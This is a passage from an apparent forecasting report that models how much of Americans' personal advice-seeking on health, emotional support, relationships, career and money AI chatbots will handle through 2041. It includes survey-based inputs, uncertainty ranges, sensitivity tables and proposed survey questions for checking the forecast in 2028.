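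The panel's data suggest that working in the industry doesn't by itself make people's forecasts bolder. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between LEAP's expert groups showed a statistically significant difference, about what chance would produce, and industry experts forecast much like economists. Forecasting Research Institute counts only 20 people from five leading AI companies among its 76 industry members, so this is weak evidence about those companies. Still, it is consistent with the idea that the boldness is mainly in leaders' public statements. According to a correction to Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's 23% figure for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 is a forecast of the percentage of panelists who would later choose that description. It is often quoted, in contrast with those leaders, as the panel's probability of rapid progress.

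Insiders' statements can also help bring about what they predict. If investors believe that everyone will have an AI confidant, they pay for the computing that makes one free. Rivals who hear the forecast build their own confidants. A person who reads that millions already discuss their feelings with ChatGPT may feel less odd about trying it. The effect is strongest where the company controls the outcome, as Meta did when it added an assistant to apps people already used. It is weaker for advice, since Meta can't make people confide in a chatbot by placing it at the top of WhatsApp.

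### A rule for adjusting an insider forecast

A forecaster can use an insider's number after three corrections. The first is to discard any statement without a quantity and a date, and to convert the rest into the right measure, because a billion users is not a billion people seeking advice. The second is to assume that the change will take about one and a half times as long as the insider expects, as it did for OpenAI's target. The third is to average the result with an outside forecast, giving the insider a third of the weight. As a formula:

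adjusted forecast = w × (b + (c − b) / s) + (1 − w) × o

Here b is the current level, c is the level the insider claims for the due date, s is the stretch in time (1.5), o is the outside forecast for the same date, and w is the insider's weight (1/3).

Suppose a chief executive claims that half of US adults will ask AI for personal advice every week by the end of 2028. If 10% do so now, the claim implies a rise of 40 percentage points. If that rise takes 50% longer than claimed, the share will be 10 + 40/1.5, or about 37%, at the end of 2028. If an outside forecast based on surveys gives 20%, the weighted average is about 26%. This figure measures the share of adults who ask AI for advice, so the forecaster has to multiply it by the number of questions each person asks AI before comparing it with all advice-seeking.

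An insider with private data should get at least half the weight in a forecast of next year's user numbers, but probably a tenth at most in a forecast of habits ten years away. When a company can produce the predicted result by itself, as with Meta AI's monthly user count, its forecast needs no adjustment, but the result has little bearing on how much people use AI for advice.

The rule's main weakness is that the stretch of 1.5 comes from one missed target, OpenAI's. Zuckerberg's forecast came true in about a third of the time he allowed, and DeepMind's took about 1.1 times its outer limit, so a reasonable range for s runs from below 1 to well above 2. The formula also assumes that growth is linear. Applied to OpenAI's target in December 2024, before any averaging, it gives 750 million users at the end of 2025, which is below the actual number of about 840 million.

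It also treats every bad forecast as a late one, but some never come true. The forecast for automated investing was about ten times too high when it fell due, and allowing 50% more time would not have made it accurate. An outside forecast that already uses company data will count the insiders' information twice. Executives who know that forecasters discount their claims can also make bigger ones. A longer record would fix most of these problems, but companies would need to publish dated forecasts of how many people will seek advice from their products, and later the actual counts.

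## A worked forecast for 2031, 2036 and 2041

Under central assumptions, AI will handle about 15% of US adults' advice episodes in 2031, 26% in 2036 and 34% in 2041, up from about 6% now. The 80% range for 2036 is 10% to 55%. These figures are this report's own calculations, not a published forecast. Readers who dispute an input can change it and recalculate.

The calculation covers health, emotional support, relationships and family (including parenting), career, and money (including legal questions). In each area, reach times intensity gives *A*, the number of AI episodes per adult per month, and AI's share of episodes is *A* / (*H* + (1 − *d*) × *A*). As before, *H* is the number of episodes that would go to other sources without AI, and *d* is the displacement rate, with a central value of 0.5 in every area.

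### Health, line by line

The best series on reach comes from KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, which has asked adults twice how often they use AI tools or chatbots for health information and advice:

| | June 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 6% | 7% |
| At least once a week | 7% | 13% |
| At least once a month | 4% | 9% |
| Occasionally | 19% | 31% |
| Never | 63% | 41% |

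Adding the first three rows gives monthly reach of 29% in 2026, up from 17%. The 29% figure is probably too high. About six in ten respondents claimed at least occasional use, but Pew Research Center (2026) found a month later that only 51% of adults ever use a chatbot for anything. KFF (2026) found in a February and March poll that 32% had used AI for health in the past year, barely more than the 29% who now report doing so monthly. People may be more likely to pick something above "never" when given a scale of frequencies, and some may count Google's search summaries as AI tools.

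A monthly figure of 25% is easier to reconcile with the other surveys, but it includes people who sought only general health information. In Pew's 2026 surveys, 20% of adults used chatbots for medical advice and 34% for health more broadly, a ratio of 0.59. Multiplying 25% by that ratio gives a monthly reach of 15% for personal health advice.

KFF's monthly figure rose 12 points in 23 months. Scaling that rise by the ratio of 15% to 29% gives about 3 points a year. If this pace holds until 2031 and then slows, reach will be 30% in 2031, 42% in 2036 and 47% in 2041.

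We can't estimate intensity from KFF's answers because they imply too many episodes. If "every day" means 30 episodes a month, "at least once a week" means six and "at least once a month" means one and a half, the average adult takes about 3 health episodes a month to AI, more than people plausibly take to all other sources combined. But EMARKETER's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly* reports OpenAI figures showing that only about 5% of weekly users ask about health every day. About a third of US adults use chatbots several times a week, so less than 2% of adults would be asking about health daily, compared with 7% in KFF's data.

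In the same figures, health accounts for just over 5% of ChatGPT messages. With 26 messages a week per user and five messages per episode, the average weekly user has 1.1 health episodes a month. This becomes 1.5 episodes a month per user after spreading the total over all adults, keeping only the personal part and dividing by the 15% who ask. Use per person has been growing, so 2 is a reasonable starting value. It rises to 3 by 2036 because people seem to bring more personal questions as they gain experience.

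That leaves the episodes that would go to other sources. Medical consultations and YouGov's data on first sources imply 1.2 to 2.3 a month. The central value here is 2.5, since people also ask about diet and exercise without involving a doctor. For 2036:

1. Reach of 42% times 3 episodes per user gives 1.26 AI episodes per adult per month.
2. Half of those, 0.63, replace episodes with other sources, which fall from 2.5 to 1.87.
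3. The total is 1.26 + 1.87 = 3.13.
4. AI's share is 1.26 / 3.13, or 40%.

With today's inputs, the same steps give AI a share of 11%. That is close to the result of YouGov's poll, in which AI made up 8% of all first choices and 12% of those naming one of the four main sources.

The other check estimates a ceiling for AI's share. About 70% of people looking for health information have started online. In the earlier KFF poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider. If 70 of every 100 problems began with AI, 58% of those then went to a provider, and everyone else used one source, there would be about 141 episodes, and AI would handle 70 of them, or 50%. The forecast for 2041 is 48%, so it assumes AI takes over nearly all of search's role in health. That is a strong assumption, though people who followed up may not have done so for every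 question, which would raise the ceiling.

### Inputs for the five areas

The next table gives low, central and high values for 2036. Each input has a 10% chance of falling below its low value and a 10% chance of exceeding its high value.

| Area | Monthly reach | AI episodes per user per month | Episodes per adult per month without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 28 / 42 / 60% | 1.8 / 3.0 / 5.0 | 1.7 / 2.5 / 3.8 |
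| Emotional support | 10 / 18 / 30% | 2.8 / 5.0 / 9.0 | 2.3 / 3.5 / 5.3 |
| Relationships and family | 11 / 22 / 38% | 2.8 / 5.0 / 9.0 | 4.0 / 6.0 / 9.0 |
| Career | 17 / 28 / 42% | 1.9 / 3.2 / 5.4 | 1.7 / 2.5 / 3.8 |
| Money | 16 / 28 / 44% | 1.7 / 3.0 / 5.1 | 1.7 / 2.5 / 3.8 |

**Health.** The low value for reach assumes growth stops shortly before 2031. The high value requires reach to grow by 4.5 percentage points a year for a decade, which would still leave it below 75%, the share of people who felt ill in a given month in the 1961 study.

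**Emotional support.** Pew found that 10% of adults had ever used chatbots for emotional support, and KFF found that 16% had sought mental health information or advice from AI in the past year. In the two surveys of Americans aged 12 to 21, roughly half of those who had tried it did so monthly. Applying that ratio to adults puts current monthly use at about 7%. KFF's past-year figure for adults under 30 was already 28%, which suggests monthly use of about 14%. The central forecast is that monthly use among all adults will be slightly above that level by 2036. The low value is only 10%, mainly because the public distrusts chatbots as emotional support.

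**Relationships and family.** Of the companion users in the Elon University survey, 31% had used AI to explore a major family issue, and 29% had discussed problems in their personal relationships with it. Each group is about 8% of online adults, and the share who do this in a given month must be lower, perhaps 6%. Rainie and Husser found that 66% of daily AI users were companion users, compared with 35% of those who used AI a few times a month. More people may therefore seek relationship advice from AI as daily use grows, although the people most inclined to confide in AI may simply be the ones who use it daily. In the survey, 59% of companion users said they would rather talk with friends or family, and 11% said they would rather talk with AI. The low value reflects the possibility that this preference will last.

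**Career.** About 39% of companion users, or 11% of online adults, had used AI to think about their career or education. The forecast starts from a current monthly reach of 7%. This could grow quickly because many people already use chatbots for tasks in their job (38% of employed adults in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*).

**Money.** About 13% or 14% of adults used AI for financial guidance in the past year, which suggests monthly reach of about 6%. The easiest source for AI to replace is people's own online research. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports that 73% of guidance-seekers had done such research, which is 55% of all adults. The central forecast is that half that many people will ask AI each month. Only 3% of Americans have a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise, so the low value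 assumes that most people will ask it only occasional factual questions.

No survey directly measures intensity outside health. The starting values are 3 episodes a month for emotional support, 3.5 for relationships, 2.5 for career and 2 for money. Combined with health, they give about one AI episode per adult per month, which is within the range implied by ChatGPT's logs. The low values for 2036 put average use slightly below today's, which could happen if late adopters need AI less. The high values are two to three times today's.

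The last column divides the central estimate of 17 episodes among the areas. Relationships get the most episodes because friends and family give most advice, and much of it is about other people. The split is a judgement that affects the share for each area but not the overall share. The range for each total is narrower than the gap between the earlier low and high estimates because this forecast uses a fixed cutoff for what counts as advice.

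### Results for all five areas

| Area | 2026 | 2031 | 2036 | 2041 | 80% range for 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 11% | 25% | 40% | 48% | 19–74% |
| Emotional support | 6% | 13% | 23% | 33% | 8–53% |
| Relationships and family | 3% | 9% | 17% | 23% | 6–42% |
| Career | 7% | 18% | 30% | 38% | 13–61% |
| Money | 5% | 16% | 29% | 38% | 11–60% |
| All areas, weighted by episodes | 6% | 15% | 26% | 34% | 10–55% |

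The central inputs for the other two years, as reach and then episodes per user, are:

| Area | 2031 | 2041 |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 30%, 2.4 | 47%, 3.4 |
| Emotional support | 12%, 4.0 | 23%, 6.0 |
| Relationships and family | 13%, 4.2 | 29%, 5.5 |
| Career | 18%, 2.8 | 33%, 3.6 |
| Money | 17%, 2.5 | 34%, 3.4 |

In the 2036 forecast, the average adult takes 5 questions a month to AI and 14.5 to other sources, which would get 17 without AI. AI handles only 17% of episodes about relationships and family, and these make up a third of all episodes, so they lower its overall share. A forecast based only on health would put that share too high, at 40%.

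Overall reach, the share of people who use AI in at least one of the five areas, requires a separate estimate because many people will use it in several. If everyone who used AI in a smaller area also used it in the largest one, overall reach in 2036 would be 42%. If use in each area were unrelated to use in the others, it would be 81%. The forecast uses the midpoint of these two figures.

| | 2026 | 2031 | 2036 | 2041 |
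|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly reach, any area | 25% | 47% (35–60%) | 61% (44–77%) | 67% (46–84%) |
| Episode share | 6% | 15% (7–28%) | 26% (10–55%) | 34% (11–70%) |

By 2036 most adults will probably ask AI for advice every month, while most advice will probably still come from elsewhere.

### How the ranges are formed

Setting all the uncertain inputs to their worst values and then all to their best is the simplest way to combine them, but for 2036 it gives a share between 6% and over 95%, which is too wide to be useful. If reach, intensity, total episodes and displacement were unrelated, the chance of all four falling in their worst tenth would be one in 10,000.

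A simulation handles this better. A computer draws a random value for every input, calculates the share, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 80% of results. The ranges here come from a shortcut that approximates such a simulation and needs only a calculator. It expresses each input's range as a factor, takes the logarithm, and combines the logarithms like independent errors, with an extra term for inputs that move together:

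*w* = √(*w*_R² + *w*_I² + 2*ρ* × *w*_R × *w*_I + *w*_H²)

The three *w* terms on the right are the logarithms of the factors for reach, intensity and total episodes, and *ρ* is the correlation between reach and intensity. On the low side for 2036, the factors are 1.71, 1.73 and 1.51, with logarithms 0.54, 0.55 and 0.41. With *ρ* at 0.5, *w* is 1.03, which corresponds to a factor of 2.8. The central forecast has 0.29 AI episodes for each episode that would occur without AI. Dividing 0.29 by 2.8 gives 0.105, or a share of 10%.

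The result depends heavily on which inputs move together:

| Assumption for 2036 | 80% range |
|---|---|
| The five areas vary independently, and so do reach and intensity | 16–39% |
| The five areas move together, but reach and intensity vary independently | 12–50% |
| The five areas move together, and reach and intensity have a correlation of 0.5 | 10–55% |

The last row is the most realistic because the same events would probably affect all five areas. A chatbot that remembers a user's whole history would attract more people and get more questions from each of them, whether about a rash or a mortgage. A leak of private conversations would do the reverse. If the inputs were independent, a low result for money would tend to offset a high one for health. The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, because no long data series covers both reach and intensity.

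Correlation between inputs can also narrow a range. A looser definition of advice raises both the AI count and the total, so treating the two as independent would overstate the uncertainty in AI's share.

Uncertainty about reach and intensity grows with the square root of time, so it is 0.71 times as large in 2031 as in 2036, and 1.22 times as large in 2041. The upper side of the range for reach in 2041 is narrower than this because fewer people will be left to adopt AI. Uncertainty about total episodes is the same in all three years because it comes from poor measurement today.

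These ranges all reflect only one set of judgements. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in their panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%. If the same split applied here, adding other forecasters' views would double the variance and widen the range for 2036 to between 7% and 72%.

### Which inputs matter most

Moving one input at a time from its low to its high value, in all five areas at once, gives this ranking for 2036:

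| Input | Episode share at the low value | At the high value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 16% | 40% | 25 points |
| Reach | 16% | 38% | 22 points |
| Total episodes without AI | 36% | 18% | 18 points |
| Displacement rate (0.2 to 0.8) | 24% | 28% | 4 points |

Intensity ranks first and has the poorest data, so a good count of how often people ask AI for advice would improve the forecast more than another poll on how many have tried it. The displacement rate has little effect on AI's share, although it greatly affects how often people consult friends, doctors and other sources. In the central case for 2036, those sources lose 1 episode per adult per month if the rate is 0.2 and 4 if it is 0.8.

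Relationships and family affect the overall share more than any other area. Moving reach and intensity there from low to high raises the overall share from 22% to 35%, compared with 22% to 33% for health. Relationships are also the one area without a precedent, so the history of earlier technologies can't narrow this part of the range.

### Decisions in which AI weighs most

To forecast the share of decisions in which AI is the most influential source, we also have to estimate the weight of an AI episode relative to one with another source. If the weight is 1, AI's share of decisions in 2036 equals its share of episodes, 26%. If the weight is 0.4, perhaps because people ask AI first and then do what their doctor says, the 2036 share is 12%. If it is 2.5, the share is 46%.

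We can't determine the weight from existing experiments. Combining an 80% range of 0.4 to 2.5 with the uncertainty about episode share gives a range of 7% to 62% for decisions. The highest value is about nine times the lowest, compared with five or six times for episode share. The weight probably also differs by area. Someone choosing between two phone contracts may rely on AI alone, whereas someone deciding whether to divorce will probably hear from several people.

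### Comparison with the panel and with insiders

After correction for its high starting figure, the expert panel's forecast for 2040 was that 15% to 20% of adults would use AI for companionship every day. If each of them has one conversation a day, the average across all adults is 4.6 to 6.1 conversations a month. The forecast here for emotional support in 2041 is only 1.4 episodes a month.

Much of this gap comes from different definitions, because the panel's question also covers social chat and simulated relationships. The two forecasts would agree if between a quarter and a third of those conversations included a request for support or advice. With the panel's uncorrected 30%, that share would have to be about one in seven.

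No insider has published a dated forecast of AI's episode share, so this comparison uses a hypothetical one. Suppose a chief executive claims that AI will handle 80% of advice by 2036. Assuming the change takes half again as long lowers the 2036 figure to 55%. Giving that figure a tenth of the weight, which suits a forecast of habits ten years ahead, raises the central estimate from 26% to 29%. Giving it a third of the weight would raise the estimate to 36%. Both estimates are well within the forecast's 80% range.

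The original 80% share would require nearly 23 AI advice episodes per adult per month. That is more than four times the central forecast and more than the central estimate of all the advice people now seek.

### Younger people and other countries

For adults under 30, the forecast for 2031 is about 20%, compared with 15% for all adults. The higher figure comes from multiplying reach in each area by the current ratio of young adults' use to all adults' use, which is about 1.25 for health, 1.8 for emotional support, 1.5 for money and 1.33 for the other two areas. The health ratio is small because middle-aged people also ask a lot of health questions. In Kikuchi and colleagues' survey, 44% of the youngest adults and 40% of those aged 30 to 49 used chatbots for health.

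The adjustment assumes that young people seek as much advice as everyone else. If they seek 25% more from other sources, AI's share falls back to 16%. If older people catch up with younger people after 2031, the same multipliers would be too large for 2041.

To adapt the forecast to another country, a forecaster should replace reach first and then the total for each area. If reach were half the US level in 2031 and nothing else differed, AI's share would be 8%. Differences in where people get advice can matter too. Kemp found that 43% of Canadians who sought financial guidance used a professional adviser, compared with 32% of Americans, while fewer did their own research online (59% against 73%). AI would therefore have less online research to replace in Canada. But about 30% of Canada's Generation Z and millennial adults used AI for financial guidance, slightly more than in the US, so the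 Canadian forecast for money should probably stay close to the American one.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) ranks countries by ChatGPT messages per person. The ranking shows which way to adjust the forecast but not by how much, and it misses countries where people mainly use other chatbots.

### Three questions to ask in 2028

Three survey questions could show by 2028 whether the US is on the low, central or high path. Each threshold is halfway between two neighboring paths, assuming steady growth from 2026 to 2031.

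| Question | Low path | Central path | High path |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In the past 30 days, have you asked an AI chatbot for advice or support about your own health, feelings, relationships or family, work, or money?" | Under 31% say yes | 31–37% | Over 37% |
| "Yesterday, how many times did you ask anyone or anything for advice or support about your own life? How many of those times did you ask an AI chatbot?" | AI gets under 8% of all the times reported | 8–12% | Over 12% |
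| "The last time you wanted advice about a problem with a partner, relative or friend, whom or what did you ask first?" | Under 4.5% name AI | 4.5–7.5% | Over 7.5% |

The first question measures reach. The second measures episode share and is the most valuable, because it counts both AI episodes and the total. It asks about yesterday, so people don't have to remember a month of small questions. The third tests the area with the weakest precedents. Interviewers should leave out people who asked nobody.

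The thresholds are close together, so the sample needs to be large and random. With 5,000 respondents, the second question would yield about 2,900 episodes, about 280 of them with AI. The margin of error would be at least one percentage point, and more if a few people report many episodes. Interviews should cover every day of the week, since people may ask for different kinds of help at weekends. Pollsters should also ask all three questions in 2027, because the starting values for 2026 are estimates. A change between two identical surveys would be more reliable than the level in a single survey.

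The answers may not all point to the same path. If the first is high and the second low, many people have tried AI for advice but few rely on it, as in the youth surveys. The forecaster should then lower intensity and leave reach unchanged. If the second is high and the third low, AI is taking over practical questions while people still take questions about their relationships to friends and family. In that case, the forecaster should raise the forecasts for health, career and money and lower the one for relationships.
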